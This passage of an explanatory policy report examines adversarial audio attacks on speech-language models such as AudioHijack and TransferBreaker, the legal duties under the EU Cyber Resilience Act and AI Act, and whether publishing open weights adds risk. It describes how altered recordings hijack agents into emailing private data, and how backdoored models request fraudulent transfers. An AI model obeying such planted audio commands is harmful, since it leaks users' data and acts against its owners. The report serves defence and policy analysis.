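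Chen and colleagues acknowledge that publishing an attack carries risks but believe the benefits of raising awareness outweigh them. They used placeholder web and email addresses in their attacks so that nobody could use the examples directly. Secrecy would also have given operators only limited protection, because capable attackers already had earlier work to build on. The paper describes how Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2023, in a few cases, that sounds could plant instructions in a multimodal model.

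The best argument for publishing is that operators can protect themselves without new weights, as the consultant could by disconnecting her email tool. That justifies describing the attack and the precautions, but not releasing working code, which operators rarely need and which saves attackers a lot of programming. Researchers do need code to test defences, and evidence on existing defences is limited partly because so few people have attacked them properly. A research team could describe the attack immediately, share the code with known researchers, and release it to everyone a few months later. That would delay unskilled attackers, though a skilled one could rebuild the method from the paper.

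### Does a flawed model get a number?

Security teams track software flaws through CVE identifiers. Each identifier refers to one publicly known vulnerability, and its record lists the affected product and versions. Programs can compare these records with the software on a machine and automatically warn its owner.

A prompt injection flaw can receive a CVE identifier when it affects a named product. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its hosted assistant, 365 Copilot, that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email. Practice is less settled for weaknesses in the weights themselves. AudioHijack affected 13 models, and it isn't clear whether that counts as one vulnerability or 13, or whether Vokra's compressed copy of Qwen2-Audio needs its own entry. A CVE record also normally names a fixed version, but retraining may only make an attack less likely to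 succeed.

Identifying the affected file is the easier part, because a repository revision or a checksum identifies it exactly. A record could list the vulnerable revisions of the official model, with a warning that derivatives are probably affected. An operator could use it to decide whether to limit her model's tools, even if no fixed version exists.

The closest thing to a public notice about AudioHijack is *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its AI-generated summary repeats the claims about inaudible signals and smart speakers but doesn't name any models. The OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views. An operator who found this entry would learn that the attack exists, but not whether her copy is vulnerable.

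### A firm that sells a speaker

The most important law for voice products is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Cars and medical devices have their own rules. Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026.

Suppose a firm builds an open-weight speech-language model into a kitchen speaker. The left column below summarises what the law requires. The right column is an interpretation, because the Act doesn't mention model weights.

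| Duty of the manufacturer | What it would mean for the speech model |
|---|---|
| Check components from third parties, including free open-source ones | Look at the model's update history, search for known flaws, test it with adversarial audio |
| Handle vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter | Maintain the model even after its provider has moved on to a new one |
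| Keep every security update available for at least ten years | Store corrected model files and filters on a server |
| Report a component's flaw to whoever maintains it, and share any fix | Tell the provider about an attack and pass on the code or documentation for a repair |
| Tell buyers the month and year when support ends | Give a date that covers the model as well as the rest of the speaker |

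The duty to handle vulnerabilities applies to the whole speaker, including all its components, so it hardly matters whether the model's weights count as software. One could argue that they don't, because the European Union defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and a weight file consists of numbers. But a vulnerability is any weakness in the product that an attacker can exploit, and the speaker has one if a recording can make it send out its owner's calendar.

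The suggested checks on components would probably reveal little about a speech model. A vulnerability database won't help if nobody records flaws in weights, and the short update history of Qwen2-Audio's chat version shows no pattern of security fixes. The manufacturer would therefore have to rely on its own tests, which would need to include new adversarial recordings computed against the finished speaker.

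The law doesn't require the firm to make the model immune to adversarial audio, which nobody can currently do. In July 2026 the European Commission issued non-binding guidance on the Act. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that manufacturers cannot eliminate every risk but must reduce it to an appropriate level, and that cost doesn't excuse falling short. If the available protections aren't enough, manufacturers may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A firm that can't stop recordings from hijacking its speaker might therefore have to remove the email function or require on-screen confirmation.

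The firm can usually install a retrained model without repeating the formal assessment of the product. Under the Act, a security update that only lowers the risk is not a "substantial modification", even if it changes how the product performs. A new model that also lets the speaker make payments would probably be one, because new functions give attackers more to exploit.

A firm that has released substantially modified versions of a software product can fix only the newest one, provided that users of older versions can move to it for free and without paying to adapt their equipment. For a speech model sold as an app, a new version that needs a more expensive phone would not qualify. Speakers placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt from the new duties unless somebody substantially modifies them later, but the duty to report attacks still applies to them.

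### When the speaker's maker must raise the alarm

A manufacturer that learns of an "actively exploited" vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and how to protect themselves.

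AudioHijack alone would not have triggered these deadlines. The law requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw on someone's system without permission, and Chen and colleagues attacked models in controlled tests. The Act also lets researchers and others report any vulnerability voluntarily. Once a remedy exists, ENISA adds publicly known flaws from mandatory or voluntary reports to the European vulnerability database, in agreement with the manufacturer. This could eventually give speech products a public record like the one CVE provides for other software. But a flaw with no remedy would not enter the database by this route, even though operators most need warning about such flaws.

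A manufacturer that fails to supply security updates may also have to pay compensation. The Act refers to the EU's revised product liability directive, under which a manufacturer can be liable for damage from an unsafe product even if it wasn't negligent. A missing security update can make a product unsafe under the directive. An injured owner would still have to prove the damage and its cause, which would be difficult if the attack left no record.

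British law requires less. Since April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations have banned makers of consumer connectable products from using universal default passwords. Makers must also publish a way to report security problems and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Buyers could compare these periods, but the law sets no minimum length, so a firm could promise one year of updates for a speaker that people keep for eight. The rules cover physical products and the software that goes with them, so they do not apply to a company that only publishes model weights online.

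### A company that publishes weights

In one respect, the Cyber Resilience Act covers downloadable models more readily than hosted ones. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that under the guidance, software that users obtain and run themselves is a product, while software that they access remotely is not. A speech model that people download could therefore be a product. A model behind an API is not itself a product, unless it is the manufacturer's own remote service and a product such as a speaker can't perform one of its functions without it.

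It is uncertain whether a released model's weights count as software under this law. The question matters more here than for the speaker, because the weights may be nearly all that the company supplies. A company could argue that its safetensors files are data and contain no code. An authority could reply that the weights determine what the software does, and that the company publishes them with instructions or code for running them. According to Orrick, the Commission may address the overlap between this law and the EU's AI Act in later guidance.

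The company must also be supplying the model commercially. The European Union counts a free product as commercial if the manufacturer intends to make money from it in another way, such as through a platform that sells other services. But Orrick reports that a free, open-source "community version" doesn't count as placed on the market, even if it is almost identical to a paid version. A company that offers both has the lighter duties of an "open-source software steward" for the free one.

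A company that gives away a speech model and charges for access to a hosted copy could claim the steward's lighter duties by likening the download to a community version. But the free model may exist mainly to attract customers to the paid service, which looks like making money from it indirectly. Offering paid support or training would not by itself make the free model commercial.

The company may not qualify for the open-source rules, which require openly shared source code and a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute the software. NVIDIA released VoiceChat for research only, so its licence is too restrictive. Even under a permissive licence, it is uncertain what counts as a model's "source code", since providers often publish weights without the training data or the full training code. A release that doesn't qualify as open source isn't automatically commercial, but the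 company would lose the special treatment.

If an authority did treat the company as a manufacturer, the company would have to handle vulnerabilities for five years in most cases. It would not have to find and replace every copy. It could meet much of its duty by making a corrected version available, and it could warn unknown users only through a public notice. It could also keep old versions online if it clearly told users about the risks of unsupported software. Hugging Face would not become responsible merely by storing the files.

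The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds little to this. Providers of general-purpose models must document them for the authorities, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models with public weights and a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

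The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on an assumed 15 trillion tokens would need

$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23}$

operations, or about 7% of the threshold. Most speech models that fit on a laptop would therefore fall well below it. None of the duties for general-purpose models explicitly requires a provider to correct copies that people have already downloaded.

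The AI Act directly addresses adversarial inputs in its rules for high-risk systems, which include certain tools for recruitment or medical care but would not usually include an ordinary kitchen speaker. High-risk systems must resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. If one is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, its manufacturer can satisfy this requirement by meeting that law's security duties and declaring that it has done so.

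### What "as is" means

Permissive licences generally don't require developers to fix the models they release. Software under the MIT licence, which Microsoft used for VibeVoice, comes "as is" and without warranty of any kind. The Apache 2.0 licence, also common for open-weight models, has a similar disclaimer that applies unless the law requires otherwise. A user who finds that a recording can hijack the model therefore generally can't use the licence to demand a new version.

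Such a disclaimer doesn't cancel statutory duties. If the publisher is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, it must handle vulnerabilities whatever its licence says. The speaker firm also can't avoid its own duties by showing that it obtained the model "as is". It owes its customers five years of support but may have no contractual right to support from the provider, so it must be able to repair or replace the model itself, or pay somebody who can. It should budget for this before choosing a free model.

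### A hobbyist at home

A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model for herself has no manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act because she supplies nothing to anyone. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes. She decides whether to update the model and bears the risk if she doesn't.

If she fine-tunes the model and uploads her version free of charge, the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply to her. Orrick notes that an individual who offers free open-source software is exempt even if she also sells a paid version, whereas a company would have a steward's duties. If she starts selling home-made speakers with the model inside, she becomes a manufacturer and has the duties in the table above for those speakers.

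The clinic runs the telephone agent for its own patients, who reach it remotely, so it doesn't supply them with a product under the Act. But data protection law requires it to secure their medical information appropriately. If the clinic knows that callers can trick the agent into reading out other people's referrals, the lack of a patch from the model's provider is hardly an excuse. The clinic would have to restrict what the agent can look up or take the agent offline.

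## Do open weights make speech systems less secure?

Whether open weights make the clinic less secure depends on how the open model compares with what the clinic would have used instead, perhaps a closed model on another company's servers. Callers can attack a closed model too. The clinic may still wish that the provider had never published the weights if it has to take its telephone agent offline because nobody will repair the model.

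The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the amount a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea when it advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. Both documents discuss AI models in general, so their arguments need checking against the evidence on speech.

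### Arguments for keeping weights private

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use them, so it can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, even though one of the two organisations behind the document is Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may use an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones. Publishing a model can therefore put at risk people who have never run it.

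Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a company that keeps them closed can still publish them later. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which according to the safety report is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to motivated ones.

Both documents also warn that when many products use the same few models, a weakness in one model becomes a weakness in every product that uses it. Tse and colleagues expect "correlated and cascading failures". The best evidence for this in speech comes from Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*. They fine-tuned public speech recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, as a company might for a private service. They then used the public originals to compute faint changes to audio, and played the altered audio to the private versions, which the simulated attacker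 had never queried.

They measured the damage as

$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words the speaker said. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. On average it rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the weakness persisted after as much as 1,000 hours of fine-tuning data. An operator who keeps her fine-tuned weights private therefore has less protection than she might hope. However, these attacks only scrambled the transcript. Planting a command requires one particular wrong output, which should be harder to carry over from one model to another.

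Models from different companies can share a weakness too. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) computed alterations against several public speech encoders at once, including Whisper's and one called HuBERT. They report severe errors in both speech recognisers and speech-language models, and they also targeted closed systems such as Gemini-3-Flash. The attack works partly because different encoders are sensitive to some of the same changes in the waveform. In a test on 30 recordings, the full alteration gave HuBERT a word error rate of 192%. Keeping only the one direction the encoders most had in common gave 155%, and removing that direction gave 26%. HuBERT was one of the encoders used to compute the alterations, so this test helps explain the mechanism but doesn't show how badly a model outside that group would fail.

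Other results limit the argument. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tried four attack methods built on other kinds of recogniser against Whisper-small, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. The paper suggests that Whisper fills in damaged words from the surrounding context, which was plentiful because the attacks targeted only three seconds of sound. Attacks built on Whisper may transfer better to other systems. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) used Whisper-small to compute audio that also caused errors in smaller and larger versions of Whisper and in two other kinds of recogniser. A single flaw won't reach every speech system, but one in Whisper could reach many, since models such as Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni use its encoder.

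### Arguments for publishing them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that publishing a model lets more people study it, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find its harmful flaws. Tse and colleagues add that testers can use the same tools as real attackers. Outsiders have also begun to produce repairs for speech models, and the Nafez and Zhang teams each published one along with their attack.

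Nafez and colleagues' repair is useful to operators because it doesn't depend on the provider. The operator computes attacks on the public model and trains her own version to transcribe them correctly:

$\min_\theta E\left[L(M_\theta(x + \delta_{base}), y)\right]$

Here $M_\theta$ is her private model, $x$ a recording, $y$ its correct transcript, and $\delta_{base}$ the alteration that does the most damage to the public model. This version of adversarial training concentrates on the alterations an outsider can compute, unlike the ordinary version. A second part of the training keeps the model's internal representation of an altered recording close to that of the clean one.

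An attacker who knows the method can train his own protected copy and attack that instead. The first two components gave limited protection against this, so Nafez and colleagues added training on alterations computed from both models together. The complete method cut the average error rate under the original attack from 92.6% to 27.8%. This is still well above the normal 16.4%, but the reduction could turn a useless transcript into one a person can correct. The user of a hosted model would have to wait for the host to apply the method.

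Zhang and colleagues built a more robust speech encoder called ROSETok. They trained it on about 97,000 hours of English and Chinese speech with added noise, and then on 2,000 recordings they had altered with their own attack. ROSETok is more useful for future models than for existing ones, which would generally need retraining to use it.

Local models also keep audio with its owner, a benefit the safety report mentions for sensitive data in general. There is no central archive of customers' voices to steal. The recordings may be on a badly protected laptop, but breaking into it exposes only one household or firm.

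Tse and colleagues make a related point about depending on a single point of failure. In a recent case described in SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026), the security company Varonis found that an attacker with basic permissions could insert malicious code into one agent on Google's hosted platform for building chatbots. Agents in the same project shared an environment, so one compromised agent could potentially control the others and expose their chat logs. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026. The damage would have been limited to that project, and the flaw was in conventional software rather than a model. Still, an attacker who breaks into a shared server gets access to everything on it at once, while one who finds a flaw in published weights has to deliver adversarial audio to each copy.

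Nor does secrecy stop attacks on closed models, as the spoken jailbreaks of GPT-4o Realtime and the notification attack on Gemini demonstrated. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers against safeguards at around half when they had ten attempts. If attempts were independent, each would succeed about

$1 - 0.5^{1/10} \approx 6.7\%$

of the time. That is enough for a persistent jailbreaker, but poor odds for somebody who hides one command in one recording.

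Closed weights can also leak. The 2026 safety report identified no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it warned that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers. A thief would have white-box access, and the host might not know that the weights were no longer secret.

### How much risk does publication add?

Researchers have not settled whether open weights make speech systems less secure. Even for AI in general, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones. Some fields have measured comparisons. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. No comparable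 figure seems to exist for the security of speech systems.

The attack studies described earlier provide a partial answer. Publishing a model's weights probably adds little to the risk of jailbreaks, which often work on closed models too, but much more to the risk of calculated adversarial sounds.

Success rates leave out how often anyone attacks. A user's expected loss is roughly

$\text{attacks per year} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{loss per success}$

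If publishing a model's weights raised the attack success rate from 2% to 80%, roughly the difference measured on Qwen2-Audio, it would multiply the expected loss by 40. But a hosted service with millions of customers might attract 40 times as many attacks per customer as an obscure local model, which would make the two equally risky. Nobody has measured attack rates for either kind of system, so the evidence doesn't support a confident answer either way.

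Tse and colleagues propose matching precautions to capability, with the most testing for models at or beyond the frontier and lighter checks for those well below it. That makes sense for the dangers they mainly discuss, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it is a poor guide to adversarial audio. A small model that runs on a phone may lack any dangerous capability of that kind and still unlock a door in response to an adversarial recording. For speech models, the amount of testing should depend on what operators are likely to connect to them.

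### Attacks outside the laboratory

No one has publicly documented a criminal using adversarial audio against a speech-language model. The AudioHijack tests on Microsoft's and Mistral's services were experiments, and the OECD monitor's entry describes a research demonstration. The $5,000 transfers in the backdoor study, also covered in Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026), took place in a simulated bank.

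Criminals use artificial audio to deceive people rather than speech systems. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* describes a reported $108 million fraud against the Italian bank Fideuram, in which criminals sent a WhatsApp message impersonating the group's chief executive, then called using an imitation of a lawyer's voice. At the engineering group Arup, an employee made 15 transfers totalling £20 million after a video call with fake colleagues. These attacks need a few seconds of recorded speech and no access to a model's gradients. Employees will be the better target as long as they can move far more money than voice assistants can.

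The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because many operators of local models keep no logs and a hijacked reply can look like an ordinary malfunction. It is compatible with a few attacks, but hard to reconcile with a large campaign unless victims almost never recognise an attack. If victims recognise and report one attack in 100, for example, the chance that none is reported is $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ for ten attacks, but only $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.004\%$ for 1,000.

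### What a wrong output could do

The harm depends on what the model is connected to and whether anyone checks its output before it is acted on. The examples in the table are based on how such systems typically work, not on records of actual harm.

| Setting | Possible connections | If the output is garbled | If the attacker chooses the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Locks, heating, email, shopping | The owner repeats herself | An unlocked door, a leaked calendar |
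| Vehicle | Navigation, calls, windows | A distracted driver | A false destination, an open window at speed |
| Call centre | Customer records, bookings, refunds | Callers wait for staff | Another customer's details, a fraudulent refund |
| Medical transcription | Patient records, draft letters | The doctor rewrites the note | A plausible error in a diagnosis or dose |
| Emergency services | Call transcripts, translation, suggested priorities | Delay while the call-taker asks again | A wrong address or priority |

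There is some laboratory evidence of a risk to homes. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) computed one reusable alteration for each of three phrases, including "Unlock the door", and added it to recordings from collections not used to compute it. The model produced the target phrase in 72.8% to 92.6% of cases on average, depending on the phrase. The test did not involve an actual lock, and a well-designed lock would ask for a PIN.

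In a vehicle, the most important safeguard is to give the speech model no control over steering or braking. Nafez and colleagues name in-vehicle voice interfaces as a safety-critical use, but they tested recognisers without testing any cars. Even a garbled transcript could be dangerous if the driver looks down to see what went wrong.

A doctor will notice a garbled note but may not notice that the word "not" is missing. Help Net Security reports that one version of the backdoored speech models reversed a speaker's meaning by adding or dropping "not", and succeeded about a third of the time. Nobody has shown the same result with adversarial audio on a model without a backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the audio into the consultation, and would have little opportunity to do so unless the clinic transcribes recordings that patients send in.

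Mistakes in emergency services could be fatal, but adversarial audio may add less risk there than one might expect. A human call-taker normally hears the caller directly, and a malicious caller can already give a false address in plain speech. The risk would rise considerably if a service let a model answer calls or set priorities on its own, because nobody would hear the original words and even a short delay can matter.

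Call-centre and home agents are therefore the more immediate concern. Each mistake does less damage, but these agents can act without anyone listening.

### From one recording to many victims

An attack on thousands of people at once would need a widely shared model, a recording that reaches many copies of it, tools that can do damage, and no effective human check. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

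There is good evidence that copies and close relatives of a model share weaknesses, but there is no count of how many copies are running. An AudioHijack recording targets one model, which limits its reach. An attacker might put alterations targeting several models in different parts of the same podcast, though nobody appears to have tested this.

The same file can also work against many users, whatever they ask. Chen and colleagues used Earnings-22, a collection of company earnings calls, for their test on long clips. This is a realistic choice because many investors' software might process the same call on the same day. Reaching many devices through the air is much less plausible, since the attack in the playback test was audible and weakened with distance. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* reports that the AudioHijack team also injected sound into a live voice chat, but this is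 a second-hand account.

In laboratory tests, agents have emailed private data after hearing an altered recording. It is unknown how many real assistants both process outside audio and have access to such tools. Voxtral-Mini's questions to the user stopped some attacks, but most of the AI agent users in the small survey mentioned earlier had chosen to approve everything automatically.

A rough calculation shows how much these conditions narrow the attack. Suppose that a million people follow a podcast and 1% have an assistant process it. Of those assistants, 5% run the targeted model, 10% of these can send email in the same session, and half of the remainder do so without approval. The number of exposed users is

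$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.50 = 25$

That means 15 to 24 victims at the calendar-and-email attack's success rates of 59% to 95%. The inputs are invented, but scattered hobbyists are hard to attack in bulk.

A mass-market product could change this, because every unit would have the same model, tools and approval rules. If a firm sold 200,000 speakers that could email without approval, and 1% of them processed the podcast, 2,000 would be exposed and between 1,180 and 1,900 owners would lose data. If the speakers ran a closed model, the attacker would first have to extract its weights or rely on a related open model.

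Even then, the email address in the recording is fixed, so one alert victim could get the email provider to block it for everyone. Nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence, even in a simulation. The possibility justifies strict approval rules in mass-market products, but it doesn't show that open speech models already pose a large-scale danger.

### Would it help to withhold future weights?

Withholding new weights would not protect people who keep using the old ones. Suppose every provider stopped publishing speech model weights today, and owners replaced their existing devices evenly over eight years. After two years, three-quarters of those devices would still run models whose weights attackers already have.

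New products would be more secure if they used a closed model with its own encoder, because attackers would have to rely on transfer from other models, which is much less reliable. The benefit would be smaller if the provider reused a public component such as Whisper's encoder, as AudioHijack's results on Voxtral-Small suggest. It would be even smaller if only one provider kept its model closed, because attackers could still combine encoders from competitors' releases, as Zhang and colleagues did.

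It is difficult to judge releases one at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable. In speech, every new public encoder could make a combined attack slightly more general. It also gives defenders another system to study, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Withholding weights also leaves some users less secure. Someone who needs speech recognition without a network connection, or who can't send patients' voices to another company, would have to keep using an ageing open model. Such users can benefit from any more robust models that providers learn to train only if somebody publishes the weights.

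Delaying publication would be a more promising compromise. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access through an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. A speech provider could use a similar delay to have outsiders compute adversarial audio against the model and its planned defences, then fix the flaws they found while it still controlled every copy. The provider should expect attackers to find more flaws after publication, because they will have the weights for years, compared with a few months at most for the testers.
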